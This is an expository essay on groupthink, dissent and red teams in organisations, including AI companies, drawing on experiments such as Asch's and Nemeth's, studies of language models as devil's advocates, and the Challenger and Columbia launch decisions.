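# Red teams and dissent inside AI organisations, and whether rewarding contradiction reduces groupthink

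## What groupthink, dissent and red teams are

Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group to put agreement ahead of realistically assessing its options. Organisations that want to guard against it set up red teams, whose job is to attack a plan or product. They may also assign a group member to argue the other side, or promise staff that they won't be penalised for objecting. These safeguards are as useful at AI companies as elsewhere, because groups of colleagues there decide whether a model is safe to release.

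Suppose five engineers and a manager meet the day before a launch to go through the last checks. One engineer says she is not sure that a component will hold. The manager replies that everyone else is ready and asks her to be a team player, so she drops the point. The other engineers, some of whom may have had doubts too, take her silence for consent, and the manager records a unanimous decision.

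### Janis's theory

The journalist William H. Whyte coined the word "groupthink" in 1952. The psychologist Irving Janis gave it its present meaning in *Groupthink*: the way people think when the search for agreement becomes "so dominant in a cohesive in-group" that it overrides realistic appraisal of the alternatives. He set out the theory in a magazine article in 1971 and a book in 1972, which he revised in 1982. He studied American government failures, including the lack of preparation at Pearl Harbor, the escalation of the Vietnam War and the 1961 invasion of Cuba by exiles at the Bay of Pigs.

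Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members share an illusion of invulnerability, explain warnings away together, assume they are morally right and see their opponents as too evil, weak or stupid to be worth understanding. They put direct pressure on anyone who voices doubts, censor themselves and mistake silence for unanimity. Some act as "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the leader and the rest of the group.

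Direct pressure on dissenters can be gentle. President Kennedy probably asked more sceptical questions about the Bay of Pigs plan than anyone else present, yet he let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately and did not ask whether anyone shared it. At the most important meeting, he asked each person at the table to vote but skipped Arthur Schlesinger, an adviser he knew had serious misgivings. President Johnson's circle "domesticated" doubters, accepting them as long as they kept their doubts from outsiders and did not challenge the group's basic assumptions. Johnson used to greet one such adviser, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing," the kind of joke that lets someone speak but encourages everyone else to give his views little weight.

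Self-censorship means that doubters hold back their own objections. Schlesinger had set out his in a memorandum to President Kennedy and Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, but in the meetings he raised only what he later called "a few timid questions", which he blamed on the circumstances of the discussion. Such silence creates an illusion of unanimity because the others count each quiet member as a supporter. Robert Kennedy and Rusk acted as mindguards, shielding the group from dissent. Kennedy took Schlesinger aside at a party and told him not to push the matter further, and Rusk never passed on the strong objections of three officials outside the group. Several people had therefore seen what was wrong with the plan and told someone, but the group never discussed their objections.

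Janis distinguished groupthink from deliberately staying silent to escape punishment. In groupthink, members have absorbed the group's norms so fully that they come to believe in whatever the leader or the majority favours. A promise that nobody will be punished for objecting may free a frightened engineer to speak, but it does nothing for one who has talked herself out of her doubt. Both kinds of agreement seem to occur. James Esser's 1998 review of the research, *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, describes a reanalysis by the psychologist Clark McCauley of six decisions that showed groupthink. McCauley judged that in two of them, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, members agreed in public but not in private, and that in the other four they had come to believe in the group's choice.

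Janis proposed nine remedies, most of them jobs for the leader:

- Give every member the role of critical evaluator, and accept criticism of the leader's own judgement.
- Stay impartial at the start, without stating a preference.
- Set up several outside groups, under different leaders, to work on the same question.
- Have members talk the matter over with trusted colleagues in their own units and report back.
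- Invite outside experts and encourage them to challenge the core members.
- Appoint at least one devil's advocate at every meeting that weighs alternatives.
- Where there is a rival, spend a long session on the rival's warning signals and possible intentions.
- Split the group into subgroups from time to time, then bring them together to argue out their differences.
- Hold a "second-chance" meeting after a preliminary consensus, at which everyone states their remaining doubts.

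Janis drew many of these practices from two successes, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis, rather than from trials. But Esser reports that McCauley divided the missile crisis into two decisions and counted the first as groupthink. Kennedy's advisers quickly settled on a tough military response, and only then weighed carefully what form it should take. Janis also admitted that open criticism can prolong debate when a crisis needs a quick answer, that it can leave people hurt and angry, and that outside groups may leak secrets.

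### What later research supports

People have since applied the term groupthink to everything from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to Brexit, but there has been comparatively little research on it. Marlene Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies. Researchers had rarely found the full set of symptoms together. Few experiments had produced the bad decisions that groupthink is supposed to cause, and nobody had confirmed that the theory's conditions lead to the symptoms and the symptoms to bad decisions. Later work did not resolve these problems. The management scholar Ramon Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, cites an experiment from 2000 in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions and found two results as predicted and seven that were significant in the opposite direction.

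The part of groupthink theory that holds up best concerns leaders and procedures. Four of the laboratory studies that Esser reviewed supported the prediction about leaders, and a fifth gave mixed results. In a typical design, the experimenter trains one person to lead a discussion either by pushing a solution or by inviting everyone's views, then counts the facts and proposals that come up. Some experimenters gave each member a piece of information that the others lacked, so that observers could count instances of self-censorship. Groups under directive leaders generally raised fewer facts or fewer solutions. In Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment, they also tended to accept the solution that the leader had announced early on, although members privately agreed with it less.

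Procedure matters too, though the evidence is thinner. Tatsuya Kameda and Shinkichi Sugimori found that groups made poorer decisions when they had to be unanimous than when a majority was enough. Outside the laboratory, Philip Tetlock and colleagues rated ten historical cases against a standard set of descriptions of how groups behave. They found that faults of structure and procedure were strongly linked to the pursuit of agreement, while cohesion was only weakly linked to it. Another team, which included Janis, scored 19 international crises and found that outcomes tended to be worse the more defects there were in how American presidents and their advisers made decisions.

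Esser found weak support or none for a claim central to Janis's theory, that the danger of groupthink grows with a group's amiability and team spirit. In three of the laboratory studies, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of looser ones. One reason, which Janis himself had noticed, is that people who feel accepted by their colleagues have less to fear from disagreeing with them. All eight of the decisions that McCauley examined came from cohesive groups, including the two that went well, so cohesion doesn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones either.

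Most experimenters treated cohesion as mutual liking, which may be the wrong thing to measure. Bertram Raven, who studied the Watergate cover-up, concluded that President Nixon's men did not much care for one another, and that loyalty to Nixon and a wish to belong held them together. In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues made students feel like a group by having them discuss what they had in common and wear group labels. They threatened some groups by saying that a videotape of a poor performance would be used in training classes. Groups with both the labels and the threat made poor decisions, as the theory predicts, but so did groups with neither. In a further experiment, they gave threatened groups a distraction that could serve as an excuse for failure, and those groups made better decisions.

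On this reading, members keep quiet to protect the group's good name. Turner and Pratkanis (1994), in *Social Identity Maintenance Prescriptions for Preventing Groupthink*, therefore warned that the usual remedies have pitfalls when people are defending an identity. They advised leaders both to reduce the pressure to protect the group and to encourage intellectual conflict.

In 2005 Robert Baron went further, arguing that Janis's conditions are not needed to produce the symptoms and often do not even strengthen them. In his account, the symptoms arise under ordinary conditions, when people identify with the group, understand its norms clearly, and lack confidence in their own abilities. If Baron is right, a routine meeting can go wrong in much the same way as a war cabinet. A friendly team would then not be a warning sign in itself, and a better sign would be a leader who announces the answer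 before the discussion starts.

Aldag would rather drop the theory of groupthink. He fairly complains that many writers call any process that led to a bad outcome groupthink, which makes the diagnosis true by definition. He accepts the word as shorthand for relying too much on agreement, and he grants that the remedies may help in the right setting. To explain a decision rather than just label it, one has to find out who doubted what, whom they told and what happened next.

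### Dissent, silence and red teams

Researchers who study organisations have terms for parts of that inquiry. Voice means reporting a problem to people who could act on it. Silence means knowingly withholding the problem, so an engineer who never spotted the weak component is not silent in this sense. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as objecting or admitting a mistake, without being punished. Because the belief must be shared, one unusually brave member does not make a team psychologically safe. Researchers measure psychological safety by asking the team's members.

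A chilling effect occurs when people keep quiet because of what they believe happened to others who spoke up, whether or not that belief is correct. Contracts can also keep people quiet, most directly through a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids a current or former employee from criticising the company.

Genuine dissent comes from someone who believes what they are arguing, while assigned dissent, which research papers often call contrived dissent, comes from someone given the job of arguing the other side, such as a devil's advocate. Much of the appeal of assigned dissent is that the critic takes little personal risk. That may also be its weakness, because colleagues who know the critic is playing a part can listen and then ignore the objections.

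A red team is a group whose job is to criticise, and the term covers two different kinds of work. A decision red team challenges its own organisation's plans, assumptions or forecasts. A model red team looks for harmful or unsafe behaviour in an AI system, for instance by trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon. An outside evaluator, such as METR, is independent of the developer and may also test models or review the developer's safety claims.

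A company can have an excellent model red team and no decision red team. Suppose testers find forty ways to make a chatbot misbehave and engineers fix thirty-eight. Nobody in that process has the job of asking whether the release date leaves enough time for testing, whether the two remaining faults should stop the launch, or whether the company is testing for the right dangers. These questions are about executives' judgement, so testers who raise them are stepping outside their assignment and run the same risks as any other employee who contradicts the boss.

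### Four steps from noticing to acting

An objection helps only if someone notices the problem and voices it, and the people deciding hear the objection and act on it. Fixing one of these four steps may not fix the others.

Suppose each of the five engineers at the launch meeting has a 0.3 chance of noticing the flaw. The chance that at least one of them notices is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If an engineer who notices speaks up with probability 0.2, each engineer has a 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 chance of both noticing and speaking, and the chance that anyone voices the flaw is 1 − 0.94⁵, or 27%. If the team becomes much more open and that 0.2 rises to 0.8, the chance that anyone voices it rises to 1 − 0.76⁵, or 75%.

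That is a large gain from a change in culture alone. But a voiced warning still has to reach the people deciding and persuade them. If half of the voiced warnings do, the 75% falls to 37%, and even a team that speaks freely will launch with the flaw more often than not.

The calculation is correct only if the engineers judge independently, so that one can catch what another misses. Colleagues who trained together and trust the same test may not judge independently. In the extreme case, they share one belief about the component, so there is a 0.3 probability that all five see the flaw and a 0.7 probability that none do.

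| Chance that an engineer who notices speaks | Someone voices the flaw, if the five judge independently | Someone voices the flaw, if all five share one belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 27% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 75% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 83% | 30% |

When team members share a belief, more openness soon stops helping, because even a fearless team cannot voice a flaw that nobody has noticed, and 70% of the time nobody has. Adding someone who thinks differently helps more. If the timid team gains one outsider who has the same 0.3 chance of noticing the flaw, judges independently of the others and speaks up with probability 0.8, someone voices the flaw 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the fearless team of five.

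## Experiments with assigned critics and genuine dissenters

The outsider who joined the timid team of engineers helped by noticing what the others had missed. A dissenter can also make it easier for colleagues to say what they have already noticed, an effect psychologists have measured since the 1950s.

### One ally against a majority

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Solomon Asch (1955) described an experiment that he had told students was about visual judgement. Seven to nine young men sat in a classroom and said in turn which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The real subject sat near the end, so he heard most of the others' answers before giving his own aloud.

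Without pressure from a majority, people make mistakes on the task less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 subjects gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never gave in, while some gave in on almost every round. Some who yielded told Asch they had quickly concluded the others must be right. Others suspected the majority were following the first person to speak, but went along anyway.

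Adding people to the majority made little difference after the third. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and the rate stayed between 30% and 40% with larger majorities of up to 15.

In Asch's experiments, subjects erred about 9% of the time when one other person in the room answered correctly, a quarter as often as when they had no ally. Errors also fell to 9% when a dissenter chose a line further from the truth than the majority's choice. A dissenter whose answer was wrong, but closer to the truth than the majority's, cut errors by about a third.

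Losing an ally could undo the benefit of having one. In one version, the ally answered correctly for six rounds, and 18 of 27 subjects stayed completely independent. When he then joined the majority, the subjects began to conform about as often as people who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when he instead left the room for an appointment with the dean. If offices work the same way, an objector who gives in may make the remaining doubters more likely to conform than one who is called away.

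Later studies have replicated the basic result. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment at the University of Bern with 210 people and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid participants for correct answers. Group pressure also influenced people's answers to political questions, with a conformity rate of 38%. They cite a review of 44 close replications, in which the average error rate was 25%.

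Paying people to be right may not help when the problem is hard. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment in which 90 people identified suspects while two actors gave wrong answers. The chance of winning $20 roughly halved conformity when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was difficult. The experiment was small, but it makes sense that people who care about the answer and can't work it out would rely on what others say.

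### Hidden profiles

In many meetings, unlike in Asch's experiments, nobody can see the right answer alone because each person knows something the others don't. Psychologists study this with a hidden profile task, in which members can identify the best option only by pooling what each of them alone knows.

Suppose three engineers must choose between two valves. Valve A has three advantages, which all the engineers know about. Valve B has four advantages, but only one is common knowledge, and each engineer knows one of the other three. Before the meeting, every engineer therefore counts three advantages for A and two for B. If they share everything they know, B wins by four to three.

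If the meeting opens with a show of hands, all three vote for A and it ends there. Nobody has censored herself or feared the boss, so a promise not to punish objections would not have changed the result.

Discussion may not help them, because facts that everyone knows have more chances to come up. Suppose each engineer has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact she knows. A fact known to all three then has a 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, chance of coming up, compared with 40% for a fact known to only one. The chance that all three private facts come up is 0.4³, or about 6%.

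Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the first hidden-profile experiment in 1985. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports that 83% of the groups chose the best option when every member had all the information, but only 18% did when members had to pool it.

Even when someone mentions a fact that only they knew, the others may not take it seriously. People give more weight to facts that several members can confirm, that they brought up themselves, or that support what they already prefer. Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, tried to train people out of these habits by explaining them and having each group do an exercise that demonstrated one of them. The trained groups discussed more information but didn't make better decisions. Among untrained groups, those whose members disagreed at the start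 made better decisions than those whose members agreed.

### Disagreement when nobody has the right answer

Groups whose members disagree might do better only because one member is more likely to have started with the right answer. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues designed an experiment to separate that advantage from the effect of disagreement itself.

The researchers asked students to choose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only part of the file, in which the best candidate had three good points and three bad ones and each of the others had four good and two bad. After the students read their files and stated a preference, the researchers used those preferences to put them into groups of three. The researchers analysed 135 groups.

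| How the group began | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three favoured the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, but nobody favoured the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one favoured the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the information | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when everyone began with a wrong answer. Groups that disagreed talked for an average of 26 minutes and brought up 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. One of the unanimous groups exchanged no facts. The longer arguments led people to talk more about the best candidate, whom nobody had yet supported, and this accounted for the better decisions. Groups split two to one decided as well as groups in which all three members disagreed.

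The difference between 7% and 26% is barely statistically significant, and three-quarters of the groups that disagreed without anyone favouring the best candidate still chose badly. The experimenters also couldn't assign people at random, because they needed members who really held particular opinions. Stasser and Titus looked for the same benefit in 1985 and didn't find it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect that too few of the groups in that experiment disagreed.

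Still, it is good evidence that a mistaken colleague can be useful. A manager who dismisses an engineer because her preferred option is plainly worse may also cut short the discussion that would have led to a better one.

### Assigned critics against believers

The dissenters in the pilot experiment believed what they argued. Janis had advised leaders to appoint a devil's advocate, which is much easier than finding someone who disagrees. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that an appointed critic would have the same effect as a sincere one and tested this in two experiments published in 2001.

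Nemeth describes both experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the earlier one, four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in an injury case. The experimenters had written all the messages on the screens. Every participant favoured a low award, and some saw the other three agree. The rest saw one person argue for a high award, with identical arguments whether that person sincerely held the view or the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate.

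Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most original thoughts, as opposed to paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate wrote more thoughts defending the position they already held, so the exercise seems to have reassured them rather than made them doubt.

Participants may have assumed that the devil's advocate secretly agreed with them. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this by varying what participants knew about the critic's real opinion. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed objections from a script. In one version the accomplice was a sincere dissenter. In the other three she was a devil's advocate whose own view was unknown, known to be the opposite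 of what she argued, or known to be the same.

The participants then listed as many solutions as they could, and the researchers scored their number and quality. People who had faced the sincere dissenter did best, and it made no difference which kind of devil's advocate the others had faced. This is surprising because in one of the devil's advocate versions, everybody knew that the critic believed her own argument, and she said the same words as the sincere dissenter. The experimenter's request that she play a role was enough to remove the benefit.

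Nemeth argues that people respond differently to a critic who is playing a part. They can't persuade her to change her position, and she doesn't show the courage of someone who chooses to stand alone. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments show only that asking someone to disagree made a difference, not why. They also measured what individuals thought and proposed, not whether a group made a better decision. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that reading an opposing view by oneself may affect people differently from arguing about it with a group.

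For the experiment in *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey recruited 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations and put them in groups of three. In some groups everyone favoured the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured whether the groups looked mainly for information that supported the option they favoured.

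Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to prevent this one-sided search. Part of the reason was confidence, since people who feel sure of an answer see less need to look for evidence against it. A model team that already believes its system is safe may choose the tests most likely to confirm that belief. The difference matters even before a meeting, because a group that looks only for supporting evidence will have less evidence on which to base objections.

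Genuine and assigned dissent can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing choice. Participants first said how they would divide money between two alternatives, then joined groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed. Some groups had one member act as devil's advocate. Over a series of decisions, groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate became less inclined to keep investing in a losing choice. This may be because the assigned role made the group return to its disagreement after each loss.

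### Why some experiments favour the devil's advocate

Other researchers have found that assigned critics work well. In *Devil's Advocates*, Michael Roberto (2012) describes an experiment he ran with Brian Waddell and Sukki Yoon using one of Stasser's hidden profiles, a murder mystery whose clues the group had to combine. In some groups, they asked one member to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage the others to think differently. Those groups did much better than groups without a devil's advocate.

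In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments on devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, a related technique in which the critic also argues for a rival plan. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite it as evidence that such techniques improve group decisions. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, also describe past research in which both techniques beat approaches that relied on experts and involved no conflict.

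These results conflict less with Nemeth's than they seem to, because an assigned critic can be better than no critic and still be worse than a sincere one. Roberto and his colleagues compared an assigned critic with no critic, and much of the older research compared an assigned critic with unchallenged expert advice. Nemeth mainly compared assigned critics with sincere ones.

The researchers also measured different things. Nemeth looked at the thoughts and solutions people came up with, whereas Roberto's groups had a mystery to solve. Klocke's trained groups discussed more facts but made no better decisions, so wider thinking doesn't guarantee a better choice. A devil's advocate who fails to stimulate original thinking may still help a group find a missing fact.

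The most important difference may be whether the critic could bring out new information. Nemeth's scripts kept the arguments the same, which was the right way to isolate the effect of playing a role. But a critic with a script can't follow up a vague answer or ask the quiet person what she knows. Roberto's advocates could do both, and in a murder mystery one good question might produce the missing clue whether or not the questioner is sincere. It isn't certain that this is how they helped, because Roberto and his colleagues did not observe the advocates at work. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues raise another possibility, that devil's advocacy helps by structuring the discussion.

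It also matters whether the group knows that the critic's role was assigned. Some of Asch's allies were following instructions, as a devil's advocate does, but the subjects didn't know this, and the allies still gave them the confidence to trust their eyes. An insincere objection can therefore work if listeners think it is sincere, but if they know the critic is playing a role, they have an excuse to disregard it.

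A company can't solve this problem by planting secret objectors, because staff who found out would have reason to doubt every later objection. But it can avoid making the problem worse. If an engineer already has doubts about a launch, her manager should let her argue them as her own rather than appoint her devil's advocate to protect her. In Nemeth's experiment, assigning that role to a persuasive dissenter let people ignore the dissent.

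When nobody disagrees, a group can still make assigned criticism demanding. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Schlitz about Finchwood Capital, an investment firm that requires a written case against each stock it has decided to buy. Someone spends several days on the memo and then has to answer questions about it. Nemeth considers this about as close as a group can get to having a real dissenter. That is reasonable, because days spent looking for reasons to say no may produce real doubts, but one firm's example is much weaker evidence than an experiment.

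### Language models as devil's advocates

A language model can raise objections at every meeting without an employee having to risk their career. But everyone knows that its criticism is assigned and doesn't come from a colleague's convictions. Researchers have tested language models as critics and as more general facilitators, with mixed results.

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group also received a prediction from an AI model that the researchers had deliberately trained on skewed data. The model was right 66% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for Black defendants with few earlier crimes, a group missing from its training data.

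A second model, GPT-3.5, played devil's advocate for some groups. It argued against either the AI's prediction or the group's majority, and it either asked questions at the start or took part throughout. The version that kept challenging the AI's prediction helped groups judge when to rely on that prediction. But most of that improvement came on the kinds of cases the AI was trained on, rather than on unfamiliar cases, where the AI was weakest. The versions that challenged the majority had no significant effect on how well groups used the AI's advice.

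Groups that argued with the most useful critic made the best predictions but rated their own performance and teamwork lowest. A manager who chose between critics by asking staff how the meeting went would therefore have rejected the most useful one.

Two later experiments used hidden profiles and gave the model a wider role. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay and colleagues, 2025), 1,475 people in 281 groups chose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had a facilitator, either a person or GPT-4o. Others received one message urging them to share information, or no help. GPT-4o got the least active members to contribute more, so groups shared more information. Neither the human nor the AI facilitator significantly affected the final choice.

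Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had better results with GPT-5. They asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. The model read the chat and could summarise it, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate when people seemed to be agreeing too soon. It was not told which candidate was best. Groups chose the best candidate 32.6% of the time without the model and 56.5% of the time with it, whether it addressed the whole group or wrote to each member privately.

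The improvement was large, but it isn't clear how much of it came from the model's objections. Nearly everyone saw a summary, and most people also saw a devil's advocate message, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A group also counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with a model were much more likely to vote unanimously, so some of the gain may have come from the model helping members agree rather than helping them identify the best candidate.

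The groups also had some disagreement built in, because each member's information pointed to a different candidate. The task was therefore easier in one respect than a meeting where everyone arrives with the same wrong answer. Córdova and colleagues suggest giving members the same wrong preference, which would better test whether a model can break a false consensus.

Unlike the two experiments above, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave some participants power over another in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*. They put 96 people in South Korea into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus. Instructions encouraged the seniors to prefer safe choices and the junior to prefer bold ones. Each group then chose a team leader or a contractor in an online chat.

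Each group held one discussion without AI and one with GPT-4o. In half the groups, the model posted its own counterarguments to the majority's view. In the rest, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it reworded and posted as if they were its own. The researchers expected this to make the junior feel safer, since the seniors wouldn't know that anyone in the group had objected.

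Having an AI relay juniors' opinions as its own lowered their psychological safety instead of raising it. Juniors rated their safety at 4.25 out of 7 without AI, 4.08 when the AI gave its own counterarguments and 3.17 when it relayed theirs. With the relay, they watched seniors dismiss an opinion that had really come from a junior. One junior felt "a little intimidated" when the AI's version got no more recognition, and a senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

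Juniors were happiest when the model raised only its own objections, and one said these meant that the junior was not the only one who stood out. This resembles the effect of Asch's ally, who helped even when his answer was wrong. But the juniors gained little influence, and the final decisions still matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time.

Only about a dozen juniors tried each version of the AI, and the tasks had no correct answer, so Lee and colleagues could not show whether either version led to better decisions. Their experiment does suggest a problem with anonymous reporting tools, because hiding a dissenter's name may protect her from retaliation but can also make colleagues less likely to listen to her.

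### Strangers with no careers at stake

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two and brought together people who would never have to work together again. A student who objected to the wrong pilot might have annoyed two strangers, and even in the experiment with seniors and juniors, a junior could lose at most a small bonus. An engineer who objects to a launch, by contrast, may annoy the person who decides on her next promotion.

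Laboratory comparisons of assigned and sincere critics are less useful for judging what works in an organisation. An assigned role protects a critic, but this matters little in a laboratory, where objecting is already safe. Nemeth's sincere dissenters always spoke because the experimenters had written their lines. At work, if nobody is assigned to be devil's advocate, people who sincerely disagree may say nothing.

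Suppose a sincere dissenter changes the group's mind 60% of the time when she speaks, and a devil's advocate does so 25% of the time. If the devil's advocate always speaks but the sincere dissenter speaks only 20% of the time, the devil's advocate changes the group's mind in 25% of cases and the dissenter in 12%. The dissenter would have to speak more than about 42% of the time to be more effective. Laboratory experiments can help estimate how persuasive each is, but they provide little evidence of how often a worried employee will speak.

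The tasks are also unusually clear-cut. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told their groups that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member knew something the others didn't, which gave them a good reason to keep asking questions. People deciding whether to release an AI model have no such assurance, and they may disagree about how much risk is acceptable even after sharing every fact. Córdova and colleagues say it is unknown whether their facilitator would help with a decision that has no right answer, or in a team whose members know each other.

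The employees and managers in the 2002 experiment had more relevant experience than students, but they too worked in groups the researchers had put together. A single session can't show what happens when the same critic objects every week. Colleagues may learn that she is usually right and listen to her sooner. They may also come to treat her objections as routine, as President Johnson's circle did with the doubters it permitted.

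## Dissent channels and red teams at NASA, in armies and in intelligence agencies

Objecting at NASA or in an army can end someone's career, even though people may die if the objection is ignored. After several disasters, investigators recorded who had objected, whom they told and what those people did about it.

### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas leaked through. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch, because cold rubber is stiff and slow to seal. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, said that using cold O-rings was like pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack.

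Testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* shows how Thiokol reversed that advice within a few hours. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C), and the O-rings had never been colder than 53°F (12°C) on an earlier flight. In a conference call, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, disputed the evidence and may have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

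Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through the evidence again, with a sketch and photographs, and stopped when they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of it.

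Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready to fly. That night the managers were trying to prove that the motor would fail, and couldn't.

Thiokol had muted its line during the private discussion, so NASA's managers never heard the engineers argue. When the call resumed and Thiokol recommended launching, Stanley Reinartz, who managed shuttle projects at Marshall, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Boisjoly's silence sounded like agreement to people on the other end of the line, but he hadn't changed his mind. He believed that managers had the right to overrule him and that he had done all he could, so his silence was not groupthink in Janis's strict sense.

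Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay. He told the NASA managers that he wouldn't want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. Mulloy and Reinartz then called Arnold Aldrich, the manager above them, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters, but didn't mention the O-rings. Hours earlier, a deputy at Marshall had suggested alerting Aldrich, but Reinartz decided against it. The launch director, Gene Thomas, didn't hear of the objection either, and testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had.

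The engineers had raised the problem, but their objection didn't reach the people with the final say. The Rogers Commission found that no one from NASA's safety staff joined the call because nobody had thought to invite them. Hardy had said before the launch that he wouldn't override Thiokol, which is more credible than a claim made in hindsight. His promise gave the company a veto, but it also gave anyone who wanted to launch a reason to pressure Thiokol.

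### Requests for pictures of Columbia

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing 82 seconds after launch. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight*, engineers reviewing film of the launch spotted the strike the next morning. Engineers couldn't tell how badly it had damaged the wing, and made three separate attempts to get military or intelligence agencies to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

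One request for images reached the Air Force. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, asked colleagues who needed them, but her inquiries didn't reach the engineers assessing the damage. NASA withdrew the request. Those engineers then learned they would have to show a "mandatory need" for images, which was hard to do without knowing what the images would show. Rodney Rocha, one of their leaders, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it to the managers, because he didn't want to bypass his superiors.

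The space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The journalist Tim Furniss reported that Harold Gehman, who chaired the accident investigation board, told Congress it was unknown whether pictures of the shuttle in orbit would have changed the outcome. NASA engineers later found in an analysis for the board that another shuttle might have been able to rescue the crew if managers had learned of the damage early enough.

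Managers had also kept doubts to themselves. During the flight, Ham called the earlier argument that foam loss was safe "lousy", but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that she hadn't questioned it when colleagues presented it at a review. NASA was trying to meet a fixed date for completing the core of the International Space Station, and most of her questions about the foam concerned the next launch. Employees told investigators that nobody wanted to be the one to say NASA would miss the date.

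### When danger starts to look normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation of Challenger in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Over several years, NASA and Thiokol had found unexpected O-ring damage, studied it and concluded that the joint still had enough safety margin. When similar damage appeared again, they compared it with earlier flights rather than with the original design, so it seemed less surprising. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She argued that managers hadn't knowingly broken rules or gambled with the crew's lives. Each decision had followed accepted procedure and seemed reasonable given the one before it.

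The official record largely supports her. The Rogers Commission found that NASA and Thiokol first failed to recognise the fault in the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. Marshall had stopped counting O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so senior managers no longer received the reports that would have alerted them. Mulloy testified that he hadn't told Aldrich about the objection because no launch rule had been broken and the matter belonged at his own level. Even Boisjoly had felt comfortable about flying in normal temperatures.

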